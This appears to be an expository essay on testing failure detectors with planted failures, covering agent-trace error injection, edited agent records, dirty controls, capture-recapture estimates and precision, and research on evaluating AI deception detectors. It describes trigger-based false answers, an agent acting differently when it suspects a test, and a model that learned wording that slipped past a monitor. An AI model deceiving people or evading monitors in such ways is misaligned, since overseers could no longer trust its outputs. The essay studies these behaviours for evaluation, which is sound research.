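# Testing failure detectors with deliberately planted failures, and what such tests cannot show

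## When the label on a planted failure is true

A failure detector is anything that examines a system or its output and reports whether a failure is present. It may be a suite of software tests, a human auditor, a language model acting as judge, a monitor that watches an AI system at work, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Two rates describe how well a detector works: its recall, the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of failure-free cases that it flags. Users also care about its precision, the share of flagged cases that contain a real failure.

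To measure any of these, an evaluator has to know which cases contain a failure. With natural failures, which arise without anyone putting them there, someone has to find and judge each case, and that person can make mistakes or overlook the same failures as the detector. Evaluators therefore often plant failures themselves. They may insert a bug into a program, train a hidden bias into a model, or corrupt a step in the record of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions. A planted failure has a label by construction, meaning that the evaluator knows the label from having made the case and not from a later judgement.

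An evaluator who deletes a line from a program, for example, knows that the line is missing, without anyone having to read the program afterwards and judge. But a test of a detector needs the stronger claim that the edited case contains a failure of a certain class and that the untouched case beside it, the clean control, contains none. Five conditions must hold for that claim to follow from the edit, and any of them can fail even when the edit is made exactly as intended.

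1. Clean start: the case held no failure of the class before the evaluator touched it.
2. Uptake: the change took effect, in the running system or in the record that the detector reads.
3. Cause: the change brought about the failure, which would not have occurred without it.
4. Isolation: nothing else broke at the same time.
5. Membership: the result belongs to the class whose name is on the label.

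Suppose the evaluator changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a loop, so that the loop runs one time too many, and labels the program "off-by-one error". The program may already have contained another such error (no clean start). It may never reach the loop (no uptake). Its tests may fail because a network connection dropped (no cause). The extra pass may also overwrite a stored setting, so that the scorer marks a detector wrong for correctly reporting the damaged setting (no isolation). Or the extra pass may only add a zero to a sum, so that the program still gives correct results everywhere and contains an odd line but no error (no membership).

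### Errors injected into working systems

Checking the conditions gets harder when the planted failure is a step in an AI agent's work, since everything after that step depends on it. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plants errors in multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide a task and exchange messages. Six such systems first worked on problems from six benchmarks, from school arithmetic to programming, with the random seed fixed and the temperature (the setting that governs how much chance enters a model's choice of words) at zero. Only runs with a correct outcome were then used for planting errors.

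For each of these runs, Kong and colleagues draw up several injection plans. Each plan lists the agents to target and the error modes each one is to commit. The modes come from MAST, a catalogue of fourteen that other researchers had derived from more than 150 natural failures. A separate language model, the manipulator, executes the plan. When a target agent's turn comes, software wrapped around the agent hands control to the manipulator, which alters what the agent is about to read or replaces what it has just written. Because the manipulator sees the task, it can fit the error to it, putting an endless loop into a program or a plausible slip into a calculation. When the run ends, Kong and colleagues keep it only if the outcome is now wrong, and they use the plan itself as the label. This procedure yielded 9,533 labelled failures.

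Two checks support these labels. The run must have a correct outcome before the injection and a wrong one after it. Because both checks cover only the outcome, a run that passes the first may already contain an error. MAST's errors include skipping a necessary validation step, and an agent can do that and still reach the right answer. The run then enters the pipeline as a success, and the error stays in the transcript without a label.

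The fixed seed and zero temperature are meant to establish that the injection caused the failure. If the untouched run would repeat itself exactly, only the injection can explain a different ending. But language models served over a network do not always repeat themselves exactly, even at temperature zero, so a failure can be wrongly attributed to the injection. Suppose an untouched run fails on 5% of repetitions. If the injected error causes half of the runs it enters to fail, about 5% of the failures that pass the filter were not caused by it. If it causes only one run in ten to fail, the share is 31%. An evaluator can measure how often untouched runs fail by repeating each one several times.

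A plan may also name more than one agent, in which case a wrong outcome shows that something made the run fail, but not that every listed error contributed. If the manipulator replaced an agent's output, the faulty text is certainly in the transcript, but if it altered only the input, the agent may have ignored the alteration and acted correctly, and the label still lists that agent as a culprit. The planted errors may also not be the only ones. If the manipulator makes one agent produce a wrong figure and a second agent passes it on without checking it, the second agent has committed a MAST error that the plan does not list. Kong and colleagues revise the labels after the run for one of the six systems, DyLAN, in which the pattern of interaction among agents changes during the run. This is sensible, but the revised labels no longer come from planting alone.

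The filter checks that a run failed, but not whether the manipulator produced the error mode that the plan called for. Some labels may therefore name the wrong mode, which could affect one of the results. Kong and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on their data and scored it on runs it had not seen, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Its score for naming the responsible agent rose from 36 to 77 out of 100, but its score for naming the error mode rose only from 20 to 28. They take the general pattern to mean that finding out why a run failed is harder than finding out who was responsible. Frequent errors in the mode labels would produce the same gap, and the scores cannot show which explanation is right. People who have not seen the plans could test this by sorting a sample of injected errors into the fourteen modes.

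Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, label only an agent and a step, not an error mode. They look for the "decisive error", the earliest action whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one. (The printed formula swaps success and failure, but the algorithm has them right.) They take a successful run, pick steps at random, corrupt the action at one of them and let the system continue. If the run now fails, they use that agent and step as the label and move on to the next run. Because each run has only one planted error, it is clear which one caused the failure, and the original run shows that the right action at that step led to success.

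Zhang and colleagues hold that the label on a planted failure is true by definition, but this requires one more stipulation. Under their definition, the system acts afresh in every step after the corrected one. If the replay starts from a step before the planted fault, the fault does not recur, because it came from outside the system. The run succeeds as it did originally, so under the definition the earlier step was the decisive error. The label is therefore right only if the planted action stays in place during the replay, or if only actions that were themselves mistaken count as candidates. Either rule is easy to adopt, but neither follows from knowing where the fault was planted.

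The dataset of more than 2,000 labelled runs mixes natural failures with injected ones, and only the injected ones have labels by construction. To label a natural failure, an analyser model that is given the correct solution proposes a repair at each step in turn, and the first step whose repair rescues the run gets the label. The label comes too late if the repair at the true step is clumsy, and too early if a repair at an earlier step gives away too much of the solution.

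In live computer systems, the main risk to the label's accuracy is that an injected fault may have no effect. Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, injected 400 faults of 18 types, such as overloaded processors, lost network packets, full disks and a faulty software release, into a demonstration web shop built from many small cooperating services. A command that puts load on a processor can succeed without disrupting the shop if the machine has enough spare capacity. The label therefore records what an expert should observe in the data rather than what the injection command did. Software first extracts candidate signs of trouble from the measurements, logs and request traces. Three engineers review these independently, a senior engineer settles their disagreements, and the team injects every fault scenario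 several times before admitting it to the benchmark. For a processor overload in the shop's e-mail service, the label lists the service, the fault type, the time window and three signs that a diagnosis should mention, including high processor use and slow responses.

This rule ensures that the planted fault took effect, but it reintroduces human judgement. The harm is limited because the fault's type, place and time are recorded, and the engineers decide only which evidence counts. Still, a detector gets no credit for finding a real trace of the fault that all four engineers missed. Even the fault's place can be less clear in the data than in the evaluator's notes. For network faults, either of the two services joined by the disturbed connection counts as a correct answer, since the symptoms are prominent at both.

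### Edited records and matched controls

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built their suite, PA-Fault, by editing finished records of a personal-assistant agent instead of using a running system. They edit the parts a verifier works from: the trace of the agent's actions, its final reply, the final state of its simulated environment, and sometimes the criterion for judging it. The suite has 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 families of fault. Each pair consists of two variants of one recorded episode, one with the fault and one without.

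In one family, the edit removes a successful tool call and its result, and the criterion is whether the call took place. In another, it replaces a successful result with an error message. In a third, it adds a sentence to the end of the agent's reply claiming an action the agent never took. The control for that last edit adds a sentence claiming an action that is in the record, so the verifier can't tell the two apart just by noticing an added sentence. Nothing runs after the edit, so there is little question about what caused the failure, which consists in what the record now contains. Isolating the failure is harder because an edit can create a second fault. For example, if the edit removes an account lookup, the agent's reply may still quote the balance. Sanayei and colleagues keep the second fault out of the score by having the verifier judge each variant against a single criterion.

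Most of their effort went into screening the candidates, and the screens closely match the conditions above. If the edit targets a tool call, no other successful call may have the same name and arguments, because a duplicate would satisfy the criterion despite the edit (uptake). The targeted call's result must show no signs of failure, even if its status reports success (clean start). For the family in which the agent sends something out without permission, they check that nothing in the user's instructions could pass for permission (membership). They drop any doubtful episode.

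Their score subtracts the false-alarm rate on the controls from the detection rate on the faulty variants:

Δ = D − F

A verifier that flags everything has D = F = 1 and scores zero. One that flags at random also scores zero. The table compares Sauron, the verifier that Sanayei and colleagues propose, with four existing ones. Two of the existing verifiers normally see no trace of the agent's actions and ran a second time with the full trace.

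| Verifier | Detection | False alarms | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.97 | 0.02 | +0.95 |
| Autorubric, with trace | 0.84 | 0.13 | +0.71 |
| Gandalf, with trace | 0.74 | 0.07 | +0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.78 | 0.42 | +0.36 |
| Gandalf | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.09 |
| Archipelago | 0.58 | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| Autorubric | 0.51 | 0.68 | −0.17 |

The controls show that Archipelago hardly distinguishes faulty records from clean ones. Without the controls, it would look like a mediocre detector that finds 58% of faults.

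D is the share of faulty variants on which the verifier reaches the expected verdict, which is not always that the agent failed. In one family, an outside service fails through no fault of the agent. The criterion is whether the agent attempted the action, and it did in both versions of the pair, so the verifier is counted as correct when it raises no alarm. This family accounts for 49 of the 637 possible "detections".

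An evaluator should also recheck the labels when a verifier's score on a single family is strongly negative. On records where the agent's claims conflict with the stored state, Autorubric with the trace scored −0.94. A verifier that could not see the edit would score near zero, so something in the pairs misled Autorubric systematically. Sauron scored 0.90 on the same pairs, which is evidence against the labels being reversed.

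### Dirty controls

The screens on the controls are necessary. In a sample of 100 other episodes from the same collection, human graders found roughly 30% of 2,586 criteria unmet. If controls were drawn from such episodes without screening and labeled clean only because nobody had planted a failure in them, the control group would contain many natural failures.

Even much less contamination distorts the result. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 controls, of which 30 contain natural failures that nobody has noticed. The detector flags 50 controls, including 24 of those 30. The evaluator counts all 50 as false alarms and reports a false-alarm rate of 5.0%. The detector actually raised 26 false alarms on 970 clean controls, a rate of about 2.7%. The reported rate is nearly double the true one because it counts as errors 24 correct detections of natural failures, which the detector is meant to find.

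In general, if c is the share of controls with an unnoticed failure, f the true false-alarm rate and r the detector's recall on the unnoticed failures, then

reported rate = (1 − c) f + c r

which gives 0.97 × 26/970 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.05 in the example. The distortion, c(r − f), grows with r, so it is largest for the detector that is best at finding natural failures. A perfect one, with f = 0 and r = 1, would show a false-alarm rate of 3%. The error can reverse a ranking, too. Take a second detector that raises the same 26 false alarms and misses all 30 natural failures. Its reported rate is 2.6%, and on paper it beats the first detector by almost half.

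The same contamination distorts recall on the planted cases far less, because a few percent of contaminated cases matters most when the true rate is itself only a few percent. Suppose the detector catches 60% of planted failures and 80% of natural ones, and 3% of the cases contain a natural failure before the evaluator plants another. If any alarm on a planted case counts as a hit, and the chances of detecting each failure are independent, the reported recall is 61% instead of 60%.

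The remedy, which takes little work, is to read the 50 flagged controls and remove the 24 real failures. That leaves 26 false alarms in 976 controls, again about 2.7%, although six natural failures remain undiscovered among the rest. For Sauron, whose 2% false-alarm rate comes to about 13 flagged controls, the reading would take an afternoon. The readers should not know which controls the detector flagged, because its verdict may sway theirs, so they need to read some unflagged controls mixed in with the flagged ones.

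### Strategic deception, where membership is hardest

One family of edits in PA-Fault inserts a statement into the record that the agent cut its work short because the run looked like a graded test. No agent cut anything short for that reason, and Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that each edit simulates the evidence a failure could leave behind. The label is true for a verifier whose job is to notice such admissions, but false for a detector of agents that behave differently when they think someone is testing them, because that failure depends on why the agent acted, which the edit did not change.

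Research on detecting deception faces the same difficulty. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false because the belief will serve some end. They argue that researchers do not yet have what they need to test a detector for it, which is a set of cases that are surely deceptive and a set that are surely honest.

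The starting point is a scale of deception devised for animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it doesn't need to go out. Its owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog need not have any idea what the owner believes. Only the poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player chooses the bet for what it will make the opponent think and would bet differently against a different opponent.

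Suppose engineers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The planted behaviour is clear, but the label "deceptive" may still be wrong. Smith and colleagues think the model is more likely to be carrying out a trained response, like the dog, than trying to make Alice believe anything. Testing this requires varying what Alice believes and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in response, as one might check whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

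Even when a model's behaviour looks cunning, it can be unclear whether the model is concealing something. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it whenever a monitor found nationality mentioned. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical words, which the monitor let through. It may have been concealing its bias or may just have picked up a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they say that the question needs investigation.

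Ordinary chat models are reluctant to deceive, so evaluators often put them into a story, where a false answer may be role-play rather than deception. In one prompt from MASK, a published benchmark of model honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured him that everything was secure. MASK counts the reply as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't deceiving anyone, and the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction.

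Smith and colleagues tested this by asking several Google models whether each prompt looked like one from real use. The larger and newer models rated most of the MASK prompts as unrealistic, much more so than a control set of prompts from real applications. When asked to guess each prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for the MASK prompts and seldom for the real ones. This evidence is indirect, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that calls a prompt artificial when asked may not have treated it as artificial while answering it.

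A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case the model isn't lying when it states that belief. Researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then called itself Qwen. An evaluator could label that as lying about its identity. But the model was very hard to talk out of the claim, whereas after the MASK prompts, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it describe itself as Gemini again. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't make the claim persist either, which is evidence against the explanation that it was simply obeying. The researchers' interpretation is that Gemini had come to believe the instruction and was reporting honestly.

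In all of these cases, the other four conditions can hold: the evaluator wrote the prompt or ran the training, the false output appeared, the intervention produced it, and nothing else went wrong. The label can still be false because it also describes beliefs and aims.

Smith and colleagues initially hoped to plant a known belief in a model by fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They give three reasons why this falls short. Standard fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so training it to lie more often may only produce more reflexive responses. Engineers can target belief directly by training the model on many documents that treat a falsehood as established fact, but they must then check whether the belief took hold, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Others who examined this technique found that it works only sometimes, and less often when the belief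 is implausible.

The last reason, and the most awkward for anyone who wants to plant deception, is that models trained to lie tend to confess when asked, which makes them poor stand-ins for a determined deceiver. Engineers can train the confession away, but they then lose the behaviour they would have used to check that the model held the planted belief. Smith and colleagues see a partial solution in beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, a model that has come to believe its user is a woman may never admit it but still shape its answers accordingly.

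Fine-tuning is one of five workarounds that they consider. Another is the less ambitious goal of detecting any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are much easier to elicit, and a deceiver usually has to make them. This is an improvement because testers no longer have to establish the model's intent. But they still have to establish what it believes, so role-play and the Qwen case cause the same trouble as before.

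Labels can also come from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When a model writes that it means to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues accept the label as generally unambiguous. They consider this sound for the models of 2025, which needed written reasoning for anything complicated. But a model that deceives without writing it down gets the label "honest" and joins the controls, which is the dirty-control problem again. A detector that responded only to written talk of deceiving would get a perfect score, while the test would count a better detector's correct catches of unwritten deception as false alarms.

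Evaluators can instead stop planting failures and study agents at work. An agent that edits files and runs commands gives better evidence of what it believes than a chat does, because its actions may contradict its words. But natural behaviour has more possible explanations than staged behaviour, and someone has to judge each case afterwards. The remaining workaround is to train detectors on simple deception and hope that they also detect strategic deception. They may well do so, but nobody can confirm it without labelled examples of strategic deception, and the lack of those examples is why evaluators need a workaround.

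Of the five, written reasoning gives the firmest positive labels and natural agent behaviour the most relevant ones, but neither supplies controls known to be honest. Smith and colleagues expect strategic deception to be identifiable in AI systems in principle, as it is in some animals, but they are less sure that every case has an answer. They adopt the view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. An observer can usually guess what an animal wants, see what it does and infer what it believes. A language model's wants and beliefs are both uncertain, and in a plain conversation it does little besides talk. Several combinations of belief and desire may then predict the same words equally well. The label on such a case would be undetermined rather than just unknown, because no further checking could settle it.

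### Classes that an edit can guarantee

These problems don't arise when evaluators define a class of failure by what a system outwardly does. Smith and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. Researchers can measure sycophancy in the chatbot's answers and train against it without deciding whether the chatbot meant to mislead, even though one might call it deceptive in a broad sense. The same is true of a missing tool call or a wrong total in a report. For such classes, the evaluator can define the failure as a property of the edited case and check whether the case has it.

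Many disputed labels are true when read this way. The model edited to answer Alice wrongly is a doubtful example of strategic deception, but it is a good example of giving false answers when a trigger appears.

| What the evaluator did | Class that the edit secures | Class that needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a tool call from a record | The record lacks the call | The agent skipped the work |
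| Inserted an admission of cutting corners under test | The record contains the admission | The agent acts differently when it suspects a test |
| Ran a command that loads a processor | The command ran | The service slowed down |
| Had a manipulator replace an agent's message | The message has changed | The message shows the error mode in the plan |
| Trained false answers on a trigger | False answers on the trigger | Strategic deception |

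Planting produces what is in the middle column, but the evaluator often wanted to know about what is in the right-hand column. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument or a further measurement, and for the processor that measurement is routine. Training also isolates the intended change less well than any other edit in the table, because it may change much else in the model besides the intended behaviour.

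There is a broader objection to the idea of a label that is true by construction. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people make every "ground truth", the reference values used to train and score a model, through choices that could have gone otherwise, even when the values come from direct measurement. A survey of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were pictures of the spot from before and after the impact, so it excluded new craters without an earlier picture. Another team's classifier was right 74% of the time when the Martian surface was divided into 14 types of terrain, and 92% of the time with five coarser types. The right set of labels depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to know.

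Högberg and colleagues also count planted cases as constructions, and mention a study that inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to test how well software and people find them. Whoever inserts a nodule knows exactly where it is, but someone still had to decide what a nodule should look like, which scans were healthy enough to start from, and how faint a nodule could be and still count. Högberg and colleagues would call a detector's score on such scans reliable in that setting, but would warn against applying it to another.

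This correctly describes how planted labels come about, and the screens of Sanayei and colleagues are a good example of the choices involved. But the labels can still be true, because a call the evaluator deleted is missing even if the evaluator could have deleted a different one. These choices affect which classes exist and where their borders lie. Once a border is defined by something checkable, whether an edit falls inside it is a question of fact. Sanayei and colleagues' review of their verifier's mistakes is consistent with this. On the human-graded episodes, the verifier, Sauron, disagreed with the graders 65 times, and all but three of those disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed.

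So the label is true "by construction" only as a claim about what the edit changed, where and when. The evaluator doesn't need a judge to confirm that the change is there, but still has to choose its failure class and check that the control is sound. Högberg and colleagues recommend, among other practices, building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. This takes unusually little work with planted failures, because an evaluator can leave every edit as it is, redraw the borders between the failure classes and score the same detector again.

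## What a score on planted failures measures

If the labels are correct, a detector that finds 40 of 50 planted failures has a planted recall of 0.8. But the evaluator usually wants to know how many natural failures the detector finds and how many it misses. Estimating those numbers from planted recall requires an assumption about how hard each kind of failure is to find. Software engineers were already working out the consequences of that assumption in the 1970s.

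### Estimating the failures that remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, putting them back and seeing what share of the next catch has tags. The software engineer Harlan Mills suggested counting the errors in a program in much the same way, with planted errors in place of tagged fish.

Suppose a program contains an unknown number N of natural failures, and the evaluator plants S more. The detector finds s of the planted failures and n of the natural ones. Its planted recall is s/S and its natural recall is n/N. If the two are equal, then n/N = s/S, and so

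N = nS/s

Suppose testers plant 50 failures, and the detector finds 40 of them and 24 natural ones. The estimated number of natural failures is then 24 × 50/40 = 30, which leaves an estimated six still hidden.

The evaluator can't tell from the test whether the two recalls are equal, because N is unknown. Suppose the planted failures were easier to find, and the detector's natural recall is only 0.4. Then the 24 natural failures it found are 40% of 60, and 36 are still hidden, six times the estimate. The evaluator would see the same three numbers in either case. In general, the estimated total is roughly the true total multiplied by natural recall and divided by planted recall, so if planted recall is twice natural recall, the estimate is about half the true total. If the detector finds all 50 planted failures, the formula gives zero hidden failures, however low its natural recall.

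*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the usual advice to introduce errors at random so that testers are equally likely to find planted and real errors. Random placement helps if some parts of a program get more testing than others, but it doesn't make a planted error as subtle as one that a competent programmer made and overlooked.

Even a correct count of hidden faults may not be what the evaluator needs. Six faults in a menu that nobody opens may matter less than one on the login page. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that release decisions are about users, and that turning a fault count into the probability that a user encounters a fault requires an operational profile, a description of how people use the program. Such profiles are hard to estimate.

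### The Air Force models

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), which the Polytechnic Institute of New York prepared for the US Air Force, works out the statistics in detail. It starts from "the rash assumption that basically the process works" and examines how good the estimates would then be. It covers both planting ("seeding") and a variant called tagging, in which two people debug the same program separately and the errors the first one finds take the place of the planted ones.

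Its first model gives every error the same chance of discovery. Even then, the estimate varies widely when the counts are small. Suppose a program has 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25 errors in all. If five of the 25 are planted, the estimate of natural errors is exactly right. If four are, it is 105, and if six are, it is 63. No value in between is possible, because the number of planted errors found must be a whole number. Averaging the results of several debuggers allows intermediate values and reduces the scatter. In one example with 270 errors, where each debugger finds 60, averaging three trials lowers the typical error of the estimate from 60 to 35.

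The example also shows why the simple formula tends to run high: one planted error too few adds 25 to the estimate, while one too many takes off only 17. A small correction removes nearly all of this bias, provided that the debugger is almost certain to find at least one planted error:

total = (all errors found + 1)(planted + 1)/(planted found + 1) − 1

For the 50, 40 and 24 above, this gives 65 × 51/41 − 1, or 79.9. Subtracting the 50 planted failures leaves 29.9 natural ones, so the correction makes little difference here.

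Chance matters much more. The 1977 formula for confidence limits, applied to the same numbers at the 95% level, puts the natural total between about 25 and 39, or one to 15 hidden failures. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to get correct confidence limits for Mills's method, along with maximum likelihood estimates, the totals under which the observed result is most probable. They covered tests of a fixed size and sequential tests, in which the results so far determine when to stop. The two need separate treatment because the stopping rule affects which outcomes are possible and how likely each is.

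All such limits account only for chance variation. In the case where natural recall was really 0.4, the true total of 60 is far outside the range of 25 to 39, and no refinement of the limits would make the range include it.

The Air Force report considers errors that are not equally easy to find. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, both debuggers find mostly the easy ones, their lists overlap heavily, and the estimate is closer to the number of easy errors than to the total. If the debuggers use different techniques, they tend to find different errors, so their lists overlap little and the estimate is too high. Likewise, when errors are planted, the estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the natural ones, and too high if they are harder. In software inspections, where several people read the same document and compare their lists, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam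 report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the unmet assumptions lead to underestimates.

The second and third models divide errors into categories of difficulty. A worked example in the report has 2,000 errors:

| Difficulty | Errors in the program | First debugger finds | Second debugger finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,200 | 400 | 480 | 160 |
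| Medium | 600 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling the three rows gives 500 × 580/170, or about 1,706 errors, which is 15% too low. Model 2 estimates each row separately. Its estimates for the easy and medium rows are correct, but it gives no estimate for the hard row because the second debugger found no hard errors.

To fill that gap, Model 3 assumes that the evaluator already knows the proportions of easy, medium and hard errors, here 60%, 30% and 10%. If 1,200 easy errors make up 60% of the total, the total is 2,000. This is correct, but its 200 hard errors come entirely from the assumed proportion. The table also uses ideal counts. With 150 errors in common instead of 160, the easy row gives a total of 2,133, and with 12 instead of 10, the medium row gives 1,667.

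A neater solution is to plant errors of each difficulty in the same proportions as the natural ones. In the report's example, the program has 1,900 natural errors, and the evaluator plants 60 easy errors, 30 medium and 10 hard. The debugger finds 29 of the planted errors and 551 natural ones, which gives an estimate of 551 × 100/29 = 1,900. The estimate is correct even though the debugger's recall is 40% on easy errors and zero on hard ones, because the planted errors have the same mix as the natural ones and so the same average recall. If the evaluator had planted 100 easy errors instead, the debugger would have found about 40 of them, and the estimate would have been about 1,378.

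The mix of natural errors is difficult to know because it includes errors that nobody has found, and those are likely to be hard to detect.

Later methods try to estimate how hard defects are to find from the overlap among several people's findings. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists four models, in which the chance of detection varies by bug, by tester, by both, or by neither. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends a model in which the chance varies by defect. But *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* describes a known tendency of such models to produce extreme overestimates and underestimates. The models also need several independent searches of the same program, so they can't be applied to a single run of one detector.

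### Chance in the score itself

Planted recall is an estimate even if the evaluator cares only about planted failures. The 50 planted cases are a sample of what the planting method could produce, and another 50 would give a somewhat different score. If a detector finds 40 of 50, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. If it finds 160 of 200, the interval is about half as wide, from 0.74 to 0.85.

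Sampling error grows when an evaluator divides a suite into classes. PA-Fault, a suite of edited agent records, has only 49 pairs in each family of fault. A detection rate near 0.8 on one family therefore has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points, so a difference of five points between two families may be due to chance.

The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose an evaluator writes ten bugs and makes five near-identical copies of each by changing variable names. If the detector always treats the five copies alike, the test effectively has ten cases, not 50. Finding eight of ten gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.94, so the copies make the score look much more certain than it is. The effective number of cases is usually between ten and 50, and the evaluator can estimate it roughly by checking how often the detector gives the same verdict on all five copies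 of a bug.

### Precision depends on how common failures are

Planted recall and the false-alarm rate on clean controls can both be right while the precision from the same test is badly misleading. If p is the share of cases that contain a failure, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Test suites often have one clean control for every planted failure, so p is one half. A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 then has a precision of about 95%.

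If only 1% of cases contain a failure once the detector is in use, then 10,000 cases include 100 failures, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean cases, which is 495. Of its 585 alarms, 90 are real, a precision of about 15%. Whoever reads the alarms will spend most of their time on false ones, even though the detector flags failures and clean cases at the same rates as in the test.

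The remedy is to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate precision for the failure rate the user expects. This works as long as recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, which they may not.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of planted errors to study datasets that software builds by reading numbers out of scientific papers. Its combined detector had a precision of 0.85 when 15% of the records were wrong and 0.55 when 5% were. With 15% wrong, the detector's recall was 81%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. If recall and the false-alarm rate had stayed the same, precision with 5% wrong would have been about 0.63, so part of the drop came from a change in one or both of them.

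The likely cause is one component that compares each value with a prediction and flags it when the gap is large relative to the typical gap. As the data get cleaner, the typical gap shrinks and the component flags more correct values. It flagged 2.5% of the clean records when 15% of the data were wrong, and 4.5% when none were. Manoj and colleagues conclude that a detector tuned on noisy data needs retuning as the data improve.

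### One pooled figure hides the classes

Manoj and colleagues built their benchmark because nobody knows which values in the real literature are wrong. They generated an artificial literature of 400 materials and about 1,300 reported values, with more than half of the materials reported only once. They corrupted a chosen share of the values in seven ways. The figures below are averages over ten such literatures, with 15% of the values corrupted.

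| Planted error | Share of planted errors | Recall, all checks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or scale | 18% | 100% |
| Label of a different quantity | 14% | 96–98% |
| Lost measurement condition | 12% | 96–98% |
| Wrong value copied from paper to paper | 16% | 78% |
| Value that the software invented | 12% | 68% |
| Misread digit or decimal point | 14% | 57% |
| Value assigned to the wrong material | 14% | 55% |

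The pooled recall of 81% is close to the recall for only one of the seven classes, copied values. Someone who relied on it would expect the detector to miss about one in five wrong-material errors, but it misses nearly half.

The pooled figure also depends on the mix of errors, which Manoj and colleagues chose to resemble their own project but did not measure. The three classes at the bottom of the table make up 40% of the planted errors. If they made up 80%, and the proportions within each group stayed the same, the detector's pooled recall would be about 66%. Better reading software could easily cause such a shift, because wrong units are easier to prevent than plausible inventions. The detector would then seem worse, although only the mix of errors had changed.

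Class scores also help to explain why the detector misses what it does. It combines four checks, each of which depends on different information:

| Check | What it catches | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Value lies in a plausible range | 38% of unit errors | 1.00 |
| Value agrees with two related quantities | 33% of all errors | 0.998 |
| Value agrees with other papers | 58% of all errors | 0.98 |
| Value agrees with a model's prediction | 72% of all errors | 0.84 |

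The range check misses most unit errors because a value ten times too large is often still plausible. The check on related quantities catches 82% of the errors in records that report those quantities, but only about 40% of the records do. Its overall recall is low because of this missing data, so a stricter threshold would not help.

The comparison with other papers needs at least three reports of the same material, so it catches no errors in materials with only one or two. It catches 86% in materials with more than ten. Its pooled recall of 58% averages over materials where it works well and materials where it cannot work at all. The second group includes rarely studied materials, which Manoj and colleagues note are the most likely discoveries. For these materials, the combined detector relies largely on the prediction model and still catches 75% to 79% of errors. A breakdown by class alone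 would not show these differences, so evaluators should also break scores down by the circumstances in which a failure occurs.

Even within a class, the score depends on how large the planted errors are. The benchmark leaves out corruptions smaller than about 5% because no check could distinguish them from measurement error. In a separate test on published constants for two crystals, Manoj and colleagues changed one value at a time and checked whether the equations linking the constants still held. A dropped decimal point produced a discrepancy of nearly 18 times its uncertainty, while a 10% copying slip produced a discrepancy of only 0.9 times its uncertainty, well below the detection threshold of three. The check caught eight of the ten planted errors, but a set with more small slips would have given a lower score.

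Manoj and colleagues say that the benchmark supports relative conclusions, such as which check detects which class, but that its percentages are not predictions for any real database. They also audited 112 values that their own software had accepted from three real papers. Thirty were defective, and simple checks caught 21 of them (70%). Seven of the nine missed defects were correct numbers under a wrong but permissible label, which fits the benchmark's finding that plausible errors tend to go undetected. The 70% does not test the benchmark's 81%, because the audit used different checks and, with only 30 defects, the confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%.

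### Conclusions that need no assumption about natural failures

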